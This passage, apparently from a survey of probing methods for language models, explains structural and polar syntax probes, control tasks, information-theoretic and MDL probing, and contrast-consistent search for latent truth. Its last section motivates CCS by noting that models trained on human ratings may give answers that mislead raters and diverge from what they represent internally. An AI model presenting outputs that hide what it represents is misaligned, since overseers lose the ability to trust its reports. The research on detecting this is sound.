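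Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that BERT lacks syntax. A probe trained on normal sentences can pick up clues from meaning because they are available and useful, and it might isolate syntax better if it were trained on nonsense. They had too few invented words to try this. The networks had also never seen these words, so the activations may have been unusual. The drop in accuracy on nonsense sentences therefore doesn't separate the loss of meaning from the effect of unfamiliar input.

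Later studies reduce the second problem but don't resolve it. Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, generated grammatical nonsense in Arabic, English, French, German and Russian, and again found that probes for dependency trees did worse on it. But *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) found a much smaller effect with a simpler probe, which predicts only whether a sentence is grammatical. Its accuracy fell by an average of only 1.06 percentage points on implausible sentences, in which the verbs don't suit the words around them. Recognising that a sentence is well formed may depend less on meaning than working out which words belong together does.

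### Adding the type and direction of relations

Even a perfect structural probe recovers only part of a sentence's syntax, because the edges of its trees have no direction or label. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell point out that a five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees of this kind. With directions and the 36 types of relation in their treebank, there are just over a billion. Without directions and labels, "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat" have the same structure.

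Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, added the missing parts with the polar probe. Like the structural probe, it learns a matrix B and uses distance to indicate whether an edge joins two words. It also uses the direction of the difference B(h_i − h_j) to indicate the relation. Training adds a second term to the structural probe's loss. This term compares pairs of edges and pushes the cosine of the angle between them toward 1 (aligned) if they have the same type and toward 0 (perpendicular) if they have different types.

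To label a new edge, the probe compares its direction with the average direction of each type and picks the closest, ignoring sign. The sign then identifies the head. If subject edges usually point from verb to noun, an edge that points the opposite way runs from noun to verb, so its second word is the head.

The two goals can't both be met exactly. In "big red dog", both adjectives depend on "dog" through the same type of relation. If both edges had the same direction and length, the two adjectives would be at the same point, so the distance between them would be 0 instead of their tree distance of 2. In practice the conflict did little harm, and the polar probe's UUAS matched the structural probe's.

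The polar probe told types of relation apart with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.74 for the structural probe. An untrained model gave 0.50, which is chance. Raw activations with no probe gave 0.80, probably because words of the same class, such as nouns or verbs, already cluster together. Part of the polar probe's score may therefore reflect word class rather than the relation itself.

The probe's labelled attachment score was 70.2% with BERT-large, 62.9% with Llama-2-7B and 60.6% with Mistral-7B. This stricter score counts an edge only if its type and direction are also right. BERT is far smaller than the other two models, but it computes each word's activation using the words on both sides. Llama and Mistral use only the word itself and the ones before it, so their activation for "chef" can't depend on a later verb.

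### Where the recovered trees go wrong

An average score over a treebank doesn't show which edges a probe finds, and most edges are short and easy. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) therefore tested structural and polar probes on different kinds of edges in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*. They trained the probes on English web text, using layer 16 of the same three models, and added 80,000 generated sentences in which they could vary one feature at a time.

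Accuracy depended most on the number of words between the two ends of an edge. In sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves", where adverbs separate the subject from its verb, a distance of three words lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy also fell with depth. For the deepest edges in the web text, at depth 10, the trained probes were about as accurate as distances between raw activations.

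Depth and word distance usually increase together, but not always. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the deepest subject and verb, "fox" and "protects", are next to each other, while "mouse" and "moves" are far apart. The polar probe did better on the inner pairs, so word distance mattered more than depth.

Surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is given the words before it, had almost no effect. This suggests that nonsense sentences are hard for probes for some reason other than unpredictability, though an invented word is a more extreme case than a rare one.

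The same bias toward nearby words causes errors in simple sentences. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probe tends to connect "are" to both "keys" and "cabinet", which makes the tree wrong. The probe made more errors when the two nouns were both singular or both plural, and when the verb had the wrong form for its subject. In a few examples from the blog post, BERT-large kept subject and verb close together despite several nouns between them, but this isn't generally true, at least for newer models that read from left to right. The probe made somewhat fewer of these errors on BERT.

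It isn't clear how much the network contributes to the low score on long edges. Diego-Simón and colleagues note that most edges in the training data join neighbouring words, which could teach the probe to favour them. The models might also represent syntax in a way that no linear map fits well, or fail to compute the right structure at all. The low score is consistent with all three explanations. The high average comes mostly from edges that a probe could find by preferring neighbours, so it's important to compare the probes with a chain, and they still scored far higher than the chain did.

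Some deviations from the tree seem to carry grammatical information. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) compared English sentences in which two words were the same distance apart in the training trees but the type of clause differed. The predicted distance between the subject and verb of an embedded clause was shorter than in a simple baseline when the verb was finite, as in "she leaves", and longer when it was an infinitive, as in "her to leave". The paper attributes this pattern to "phases", units of structure in one branch of linguistic theory. In a further test, it replaced the main verb's activation with that of a verb that takes the other type of clause. Distances within the embedded clause and across its boundary moved in opposite directions. The text was unchanged, which rules out differences in wording as the cause.

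### From grammar to described situations

Researchers can also use the polar probe to look for structures that a text describes, instead of the structure of its sentences. In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) gave language models short descriptions of family trees, metro maps, arrangements of objects, orderings of variables and interactions between people. In a typical description, the ball is to the left of the plane and below the shirt. Here the nodes are objects or people, and the edges are relations such as "left of" or "mother of".

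Related items usually appear close together in such a text, which a probe could exploit. To prevent this, the researchers put the sentences in random order and ended each text with a list of the items in a fixed order, as in "Who are James, Joseph, and Amelia?". The probe used only the activations from this final list.

The Spearman correlation between true and predicted distances peaked at about 0.8 in the middle layers of Llama 3, and the correlation for relation types peaked between 0.5 and 0.7. Both were close to zero in untrained models. The probes worked on structures that weren't in their training data, and changing the wording of the relations lowered the scores only modestly. Using new names for the items or adding more items lowered them much more. For metro maps and social interactions, adding two items cut the score for relation types by more than half.

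Some of these structures can't fit the method exactly. One person can have several sisters, for example, and a metro line can loop so that its stations don't lie in a straight line. The probe can then recover close neighbours correctly but not the overall layout.

Diego-Simón and colleagues also found that when the probe recovered a structure more accurately, the model tended to give more weight to the correct answer to a question about it. They then converted the learned direction for a relation back into activation space and added it to the activation of the correct item while the model ran. This changed the probability that Llama would answer correctly, most strongly when they added it in the middle layers.

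## Did the probe read the label or learn the task itself?

Every probe described so far learned from labelled examples, so some of its accuracy may come from those examples instead of the network. Someone could train an accurate part-of-speech tagger on text alone, but its accuracy wouldn't show that the letters represent parts of speech. A network's activations usually preserve most of the text, so a probe with enough adjustable weights and enough data could also learn the task itself.

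### What a linear probe can fit by brute force

A linear probe on activations with d entries has d weights and one bias. If it must score +1 for each yes and −1 for each no on d + 1 training examples, that gives d + 1 linear equations in d + 1 unknowns. These have a solution whatever the labels are, as long as the points don't all lie on one hyperplane (the equivalent of a flat plane in higher dimensions). The activations of Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 entries, so a linear probe can perfectly fit any labelling of 4,097 activations that meet this condition, even if the labels are decided by coin flips.

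In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted how many labellings remain possible with more examples. There are 2^N ways to give N points a yes or a no. If the points are in general position, the number that a linear classifier can produce is

2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For points in a plane (d = 2), this gives all 8 labellings of three points, 14 of the 16 labellings of four points, and 32 of the 64 labellings of six. The share is always exactly one half when N is 2(d + 1), which for activations with 4,096 entries means 8,194 examples. Perfect training accuracy on a few thousand examples is therefore no evidence about the network.

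Held-out testing solves this problem when the test examples have nothing in common with the training examples. A probe that has fitted 4,097 coin flips will still get only about 50% on new ones. But a part-of-speech probe trained on some newspaper articles and tested on others will be tested mostly on words it has already seen. If the probe can identify a word from its activation, it can in effect learn a list of words with their usual tags, and the list works just as well on new sentences. Held-out accuracy doesn't distinguish such a list from a grammatical category that the network has computed.

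### Random tags for every word

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how well a probe can learn such a list. They used control tasks, including one for part of speech.

1. Take the real task, which here is to give each word in a sentence one of 45 tags.
2. For each word type (a distinct word, however often it occurs), draw one tag at random. Common tags come up more often, so the overall mix of tags stays similar.
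3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, in both the training and the test sentences. If "run" draws "preposition", it is a preposition everywhere.
4. Train a new probe of the same design on the same activations with these tags, and measure its held-out accuracy.
5. Subtract this from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

No rule connects the random tags of different words, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag. It can do no better than chance on words that weren't in the training sentences.

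Hewitt and Liang trained several probes on the first layer of ELMo, using nearly 40,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank. A linear probe on these activations has about 46,000 weights. They mainly compared it with a small neural network that has one hidden layer, which computes up to 1,000 intermediate values to predict a tag and has over a million weights. They also tried narrower versions of both, which first reduce the activation to ten numbers.

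| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, ten numbers | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 values | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, ten values | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes perform about equally well on the real task but differ by almost 29 points on random tags. The large probe learned the random tags nearly as well as it learned English parts of speech, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe got 71.2% on random tags, which shows that linearity alone doesn't prevent memorisation.

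The usual remedy at the time was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, but it slightly lowered the large probe's selectivity, from 4.5 to 4.1. Reducing the number of intermediate values and penalising large weights each worked much better. For part of speech, so did training on fewer sentences.

For a second task, the probe had to pick out each word's head in the dependency tree. In the control version, each word type always attached to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The probe with one hidden layer got 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. A bilinear probe, which is linear in each of the two words' activations, got 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control.

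Selectivity doesn't show how much of a probe's score came from memorisation and how much from what the network computed. The linear probe's 97.2%, for example, can't be split into 71.2% memory and 26.0% grammar. The control shows how much the probe could have memorised, and real tags are easier to memorise than random ones because words with similar endings or meanings often share a tag. A probe with low selectivity may still be reading something the network computed, but its accuracy isn't good evidence of that.

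### Two layers in opposite order

Earlier studies had found that the first layer of ELMo was better than the second for predicting parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was also more accurate on the first layer, at 97.2% compared with 96.6% on the second. But selectivity rose from 26.0 on the first layer to 31.4 on the second, because accuracy on random tags fell by 6 points. They suggest that because the first layer is closer to the original word vectors, a probe there can more easily identify the word and use it as a clue to the tag. The first layer's higher accuracy therefore needn't mean that it represents parts of speech better.

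Selectivity distinguishes ELMo's trained second layer from Proj0, a version of ELMo with a random recurrent layer, but accuracy does not. The probe with one hidden layer scored 97.0% on the second layer and 97.1% on Proj0, while its selectivity was 8.8 on the second layer and 1.6 on Proj0. The probe had less access to word identity in the trained layer but was about as accurate, so it must have used something else in that layer.

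A gap of 0.6 points is also very small. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) estimate how many examples a researcher needs to compare two probes reliably. Under their formula, the number grows with the inverse square of the gap, so confirming a gap half as large takes four times as many examples. If a pilot study finds a gap of about half a percentage point, they suggest considering that there may be no difference.

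### If the activations preserve the sentence

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues rejected the question that control tasks are meant to answer. They saw no difference between a probe learning the task and a probe finding the label in the activations.

Pimentel and colleagues define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between the activations and a grammatical label, and then show that the answer is known in advance, because the activations contain exactly as much information about the label as the sentence does. BERT computes its activations from the sentence, so by the data processing inequality they can't contain more. They also don't contain less, because two different sentences practically never produce identical activations, so someone with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence from the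 activations. Pimentel and colleagues point out that even one word's activation is in principle enough to identify the whole sentence.

On this definition, restricting the probe makes no sense. If T is the label and R the activation, the mutual information is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

The information that activations hold about a tag T is H(T), the uncertainty about the tag before seeing them, minus the uncertainty that remains for an ideal predictor that sees them. A real probe's cross-entropy loss can't be lower than that remaining uncertainty, so subtracting the loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information. A probe with a lower loss gives a tighter bound, however complex the probe is. For English parts of speech, H(T) was 3.61 bits and the best BERT probe's loss was 0.23 bits, so the activations hold at least 3.38 bits about the tag.

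They also object to penalising memorisation. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so choosing probes for their selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. But much knowledge of a language is memorised, including what each word means. Control tasks also give each word a single tag, although words in real language can take more than one, as "love" can be a noun or a verb.

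Pimentel and colleagues prefer to compare BERT's activations with a baseline that contains only the word's identity. They trained one probe on BERT and another on fastText vectors, which are the same wherever a word appears. For part of speech in English, the fastText probe had a loss of 0.39 bits. BERT's use of context reduced that by 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total uncertainty. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. For the type of relation between a word and its head, which depends more on context, BERT did better in all eleven, by at most 12%. Part of speech is a poor test of what a network does with context, because most words nearly always have the same tag.

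*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that randomising the labels and randomising the activations are equivalent ways of correcting a probe's score, in theory and in experiments.

Pimentel and colleagues' main argument is valid, but it applies equally to networks that have learned nothing. A network with random weights also gives different sentences different activations, so by their measure it represents grammar as well as BERT does. The measure therefore can't answer the question people use probes to answer. BERT's activations identify the word, so they can't contain less information than fastText, but in six languages the BERT probe had the higher loss. This happened because a finite probe trained on finite data couldn't extract all the information. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that future work define "ease of extraction"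 precisely.

### Information that a given observer can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) had already defined usable information in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. In their example, intercepted coded messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computing power could break the code, but they are useless to a reader who can't break it.

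Their definition begins with a set V of allowed predictors, such as all linear classifiers. The remaining uncertainty about a label Y given X is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log f(Y | X)

Strictly this is an infimum, since the best loss may only be approached. The usable information is the uncertainty without X minus the uncertainty with it:

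I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, this quantity is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear classifiers, it is a precise version of what Alain and Bengio wanted to measure at each layer.

The earlier example of a layer that takes absolute values shows the difference. If the inputs −2, 0 and 2 are equally likely, the label's uncertainty is 0.92 bits. Before the layer, a logistic regression can do no better than ignore the input and predict yes with a probability of two thirds, so the linearly usable information is 0. The layer raises it to 0.92 bits, although the mutual information is 0.92 bits before and after.

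Computation can therefore create usable information, as it does when someone decodes a message, so it is reasonable to say that a network has done part of the work even though the text already contained the answer. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) reaches a similar result by limiting the data instead of the predictors. Its measure depends on what an observer can learn from a finite number of examples, and it can also increase from one layer to the next.

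### The cost of sending the labels

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) uses data compression to measure how easily a probe can extract labels from activations. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible, and can use a probe to do so. If the probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is almost zero when the probe confidently predicts the correct label.

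Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the cost has to include giving it to him. Voita and Titov's online code does this indirectly. Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels. Both of them then train identical probes on that block, and Alice uses hers to send the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until all the labels have arrived. The total is

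L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(labels in the next block | activations, probe trained on all earlier blocks)

Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no labels, in blocks of 10, 30 and 60. The first block takes 10 bits to encode. After training on those 10 examples, the probe gives each correct label in the second block a probability of 0.8, so each label takes 0.32 bits and the block takes 9.7. After 40 examples, the probability rises to 0.95, so the last 60 labels take 4.4 bits. The total is about 24 bits, compared with 100 without a probe.

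If the labels are harder to learn, the probe might still be at chance after 10 examples, so the second block takes 30 bits to encode. If it assigns a probability of 0.8 to each correct label after 40 examples, the last block takes 19.3 bits. Including the first block, the total is about 59 bits. If both probes would reach the same accuracy after training on all 100 examples, their accuracy scores would not show this difference.

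Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a large probe with two hidden layers. Layer 0 is ELMo's word vectors, which don't yet include context. Code lengths are in thousands of bits. Without a probe, encoding the labels would take more than 5,000.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
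| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones. This can happen because a random tag depends only on the word, while a real tag sometimes depends on context that layer 0 doesn't contain. But the random tags needed a much longer code, because the probe had to see far more examples to learn them. Across ten versions of the probe, code length always distinguished the real tags from the random ones at this layer, while accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight.

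Another version of the method directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights and removes unnecessary parts of the probe. At layer 1 of the model, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 values each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

Layer 1 ranks above layer 2 by code length but below it by selectivity. A probe gets a shorter code if it can use word identity to find the real tags quickly, but easy access to word identity also raises accuracy on the control task, which lowers selectivity. Which layer is better for part of speech therefore depends on whether the probe should be allowed to use the word itself. Accuracy doesn't resolve this, since changing only the probe's random seed reversed which layer scored higher.

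### How complex should a probe be?

One argument for simple probes is that they have less capacity to memorise. Another is that later layers can extract information from an activation only in limited ways, so information that a simple probe can find is more likely to be in a form those layers could use. Advocates of complex probes reply that a network may encode a property in a way that no linear classifier can read, in which case a simple probe would wrongly suggest that the property was missing.

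Hewitt and Liang's results support both sides. Their large probe often labelled the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, though the treebank treats it as singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the large probe combined separate clues, that the word was a name and that it ended in -s, into a category that ELMo didn't have. Pimentel and colleagues answer that the large probe was still slightly more accurate overall, so preferring the linear one would mean accepting more errors. For finding a word's head, the hidden-layer probe remained more accurate than the bilinear one in its default form, and the best probe with two hidden layers was still more accurate after Hewitt and Liang had tuned both for selectivity. A bilinear probe therefore seems unable to extract some of ELMo's information about syntax.

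Belinkov describes the compromise of reporting accuracy for a range of probes, from simple to complex. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) still calls the preference for simple probes "disputed", and Dimofte and colleagues say they report two kinds because there is no consensus. In their grid-navigation study, adding a hidden layer to the probe raised the best accuracy by 0.055 for GPT-OSS-20B and by 0.119 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

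When a larger probe is more accurate than a linear one, the gain could come from information that was stored nonlinearly or from the larger probe learning more of the task itself. Only the linear score supports the claim that a property is linearly decodable. A larger probe is useful for checking a negative result, because if it also fails, the linear restriction probably wasn't the reason.

### Random labels on a random network

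Control tasks rest on the assumption that only the probe can learn random tags, so its accuracy on them should be about the same whichever network supplies the activations. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* by training probes on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. A linear probe got 48.75% on the control task with the trained network and 35.76% with the random one. For a probe with hidden layers, the figures were 69.58% and 45.71%.

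Control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe, because a probe can memorise a word's tag only if the word can be identified from the activations. This is easier with some activations than others. Selectivity can be low because the probe is too powerful or because the activations make words easy to identify.

Li and colleagues ran into this problem while testing an alternative to probes. They put 200 trainable vectors in front of the text, left GPT-2's own weights unchanged, and had the model itself produce the tag. This method had the lowest selectivity of the three, at 19.80, compared with 40.81 for the linear probe. But on the random network it got only 13.14% on real tags, barely above the 12.58% from always choosing the most common one, while the linear probe got 38.84%. So the method that looked worst at avoiding memorisation on the control task looked best against the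 untrained baseline. Neither result is decisive. The trained vectors work by steering the network's own computation, and a random network may have no useful computation to steer.

Untrained baselines also vary. Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights, including the word embeddings. Voita and Titov randomised only the layers above ELMo's word vectors, as was done for Proj0. This makes a much stronger baseline because it keeps whatever the word vectors had learned. In a second set of experiments, Voita and Titov's probe identified parts of speech with 95.7% accuracy on the partly random ELMo and 97.8% on the trained one. The code lengths differed more, at 294,000 and 192,000 bits respectively. With ELMo's word vectors alone, the code was 462,000 bits long, so adding context through random layers shortened it more than training those layers did.

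The fully random baseline can also be surprisingly hard to beat. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which standard brain-scan analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper compares probes on trained BERT with probes on 100 copies with different random weights. If b of the copies score at least as high as trained BERT, the p-value is (1 + b)/101, which can't be lower than about 0.01.

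Probes on every layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews well above chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. The random network mixes the words of a review together without destroying them, and the words give some indication of its sentiment. For part of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. The test did not detect a contribution from training in the other layers, but the paper cautions that they still contain part-of-speech information, much of which is already in the word embeddings.

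### Controls in recent studies

Barez and colleagues describe a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. This omits the consistency that made Hewitt and Liang's version demanding. Hewitt and Liang assigned each word a random label and kept it the same in every sentence, so a probe could memorise the labels and reuse them on the test sentences. If each example gets its own random label, memorising labels doesn't help with new examples, and a probe of any size will score at chance on them.

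Several recent controls are of this easier kind. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained probes on small networks that track a running state, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. On the odd-or-even task, probes trained on the correct labels reached at least 99.97% accuracy. When the study swapped labels between whole sequences, accuracy stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%. This rules out a fault in the testing procedure and shows that the labels are related to the activations, but not how much of the rule the probe could have learned by itself.

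*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also shuffles the training labels. It adds a text-only classifier that uses counts of short letter sequences, and a probe that uses only 64 random weighted sums of each activation.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) used a control to reject results that looked like successes. He trained probes with a hidden layer to predict a model's answer to short tasks, and counted a prediction as correct if the answer was among the probe's top ten. On naming an object's colour, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.824, but the control with shuffled answers scored 0.882. All six models he tested showed the same pattern, because common colours are so few that a list of ten usually includes the right one. On naming a word's first letter, however, a probe on an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 scored 0.912 with a selectivity of 0.57.

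Nadaf also reports that 591 of his probes fitted their training data almost perfectly, and that 426 of these scored below 0.10 on new examples. He presents this as the kind of memorisation that control tasks are designed to detect, but ordinary held-out testing had already detected it. The control was needed for the colours, where held-out scores were high.

Selectivity is most useful for comparing the same probe design at two places in a model, because the probe's capacity is then the same. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) made this comparison in five versions of a model that answers questions about images. A linear probe for the answer had a selectivity above 25 points at one position, but under 10 points in all five versions at the position where the model feeds its own internal vectors back in as input. The paper concludes that these vectors carry no structure specific to the answer, though a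 low score could also mean that the answer is there in a form that a linear probe can't read.

Hewitt and Liang's design is hard to apply to labels for whole texts, as Belinkov points out. A prompt usually occurs only once in the data, so there is no equivalent of a recurring word. A researcher first has to find some other recurring feature that the probe could exploit.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will lead the model to the right answer. It found that activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position.

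The study uses two controls. The first gives all activations at the same position one random label, so a probe can learn the labels only by recognising the position. The second shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any connection between a label and its individual activation. A probe that does better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones must be using some difference between activations at the same position.

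## Can a probe find what a model takes to be true without labels?

The probes in the last section could learn part of their task from labelled examples. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, ruled this out by training a linear probe with no labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. On average, it answered yes-or-no questions more accurately than the language models' own outputs. But critics soon showed that CCS can find features other than truth that also take opposite values in the two versions of a statement.

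### Why avoid human labels?

A language model that learns by imitating human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one that learns to produce answers people rate highly may make errors that the raters can't detect. In both cases, the model's outputs are an unreliable guide to what it represents internally. An ordinary truth probe has a similar problem because its labels come from people, who are sometimes mistaken and can't label statements whose truth nobody knows.

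In an essay on how the paper fits into work on AI alignment, Burns (2022) gives the example of a future model that can predict news articles from their publication dates. People couldn't check its predictions in time to label them. An unsupervised method treats questions about such predictions the same way as questions people can answer, so its success on easy questions may provide some evidence of how well it works on hard ones.

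Burns guesses that the truth-like features in existing models correspond roughly to "what a human would say is true". If so, CCS could at best have found a model's representation of human opinion. He also says the paper doesn't show that models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense.

### Contrast pairs and the two-part loss

CCS starts with a set of yes-or-no questions and a frozen model, and has four steps.

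1. Write each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" are a contrast pair, and exactly one of them is true.
2. Run both versions through the model and save the activation at the last token of each.
3. Subtract the mean of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No".
4. Fit a linear probe that gives each version a probability of being true, using a loss that contains no labels.

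The third step is necessary because the two versions differ in their last word as well as in their truth. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 3 after "Yes" and −3 after "No", and the second is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. For one question whose answer is yes and another whose answer is no, the "Yes" activations are (3, 1) and (3, −1). Subtracting their mean, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). Subtracting the mean of the "No" activations, (−3, −1) and (−3, 1), leaves (0, −1) and (0, 1), so the activations now differ only according to whether the statement is true.

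This works this well only because yes and no are equally common as correct answers. If both answers were yes, both "Yes" activations would be (3, 1), and subtracting the mean would leave (0, 0), which removes truth as well. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets by correct answer, which requires labels. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, reports that unbalanced training data can make CCS fail, and therefore questions whether the method is truly unsupervised.

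The probe has the same form as logistic regression. If p⁺ is the probability it gives to the "Yes" version and p⁻ the probability it gives to the "No" version, the loss for one question is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is the confidence loss, which is zero when the probe gives one version a probability of 0. For the probabilities (0.9, 0.2), the total loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. For (0.5, 0.5), it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. A probe trained on only the consistency loss could reach a loss of zero by assigning 0.5 to everything, and one trained on only the confidence loss could do so by assigning 0 to everything.

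To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and predicts yes if the result is above 0.5. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the average is 0.85, so CCS predicts yes.

Swapping the two probabilities to (0.2, 0.9) still gives a loss of 0.01 + 0.04, but changes the prediction to no. A probe that gets every question right can therefore have the same loss as one that gets every question wrong, so something other than the loss must determine which side of the probe means true. Burns and colleagues suggest a way to do this without labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one of them must be false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement. The side where the probe puts this combined statement should be the false side.

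They didn't use this method in their experiments. They scored each probe under both signs and reported the higher accuracy. This uses the test labels to make one choice, and it means that no probe can score below 50% on a test set.

### What CCS scored

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, which covered sentiment, topic classification, logical inference, story completion, reading comprehension and common sense. They used about nine prompt wordings per dataset. The averages below leave out one model, T0, because its training included nine of the ten datasets.

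| Method | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's own answer (zero-shot) | 62.8% | 6.9 |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 67.2% | 6.1 |
| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| Top principal component | 70.1% | 4.1 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7% | 2.4 |

Zero-shot means choosing the answer to which the model assigns the higher probability. Calibration shifts the threshold so that the model gives each answer half the time, which corrects a general bias toward one of them.

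CCS was 4 points more accurate than calibrated zero-shot on average, but the difference varied widely between models. CCS was 12.7 points better for T5, 1.7 points better for UnifiedQA (a version of T5 trained to answer questions), and 2.2 points worse for RoBERTa. The supervised probe was 12.5 points more accurate than CCS, so the activations held linearly decodable information about the answers that CCS did not find.

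The probes also worked on datasets they hadn't trained on. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% in the transfer tests, which would be hard to explain if CCS had merely learned a quirk of those reviews. In another test, Burns and colleagues put the label in the middle of the prompt, so that the model's output at the last token should contain little information about the label. CCS reached 93.7% on Amazon reviews with the model DeBERTa, compared with 71.6% for a method based on those outputs. CCS can therefore recover information that is hard to get from the outputs.

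### The misleading prefix

Burns and colleagues most wanted to know whether CCS still works when a model's answers are wrong. They began each prompt with questions that had absurd answers, such as that telescopes work because "eye beams are emitted by the eye". A model that imitates its context should then answer the next question wrongly too. With this prefix, UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

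The result is weaker evidence than it looks. Only one of the six models, UnifiedQA, had a large drop in zero-shot accuracy. Accuracy changed by little more than three points for the others, and it rose for two of them. Burns and colleagues also found that a prefix with correct answers had similar effects, so the unusual prompt may have caused the drop, rather than imitation of false answers. For film reviews, the prefix with false answers made words unrelated to sentiment more probable, including numbers like those in its absurd answers.

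The choice of activations mattered too. UnifiedQA has an encoder, which processes the input, and a decoder, which produces the answer. The CCS scores above come from encoder activations. With decoder activations, CCS accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as much as the accuracy of the model's own answers did.

### What untrained probes can do

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, reran CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets on which a supervised probe reached at least 90% accuracy. Untrained probes with random weights averaged 75% on some easy datasets, because the sign is chosen after the fact and many directions are related to the answer. Roger concluded that 50% is the wrong baseline for CCS. Burns agreed in the comments, but pointed out that going from 75% to 95% still removes four fifths of the errors.

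Roger then looked for other directions that work as well by training 20 CCS probes in sequence, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. When he trained on all datasets together, accuracy fell only slightly from one probe to the next. For UnifiedQA, the first two scored 92% and 91%. Roger took this to mean that there are many truth-like features, and that it might be hard to pick out the model's "beliefs" among them. Burns replied that the 20 probes might all be dividing the statements in roughly the same way.

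A simple example, like one from that discussion, supports Burns on this point. If every true statement is at (1, 1) and every false one at (−1, −1), either entry separates them perfectly. The two directions are perpendicular, but they always give the same answer. If the first entry is removed, the second still separates the statements, but removing the direction from (−1, −1) to (1, 1) puts them all at the same point. Roger found the same pattern in the models. When he removed the direction between the mean of the true statements and the mean of the false ones, both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%. CCS had found a direction that works for classification but doesn't hold all the linearly decodable information.

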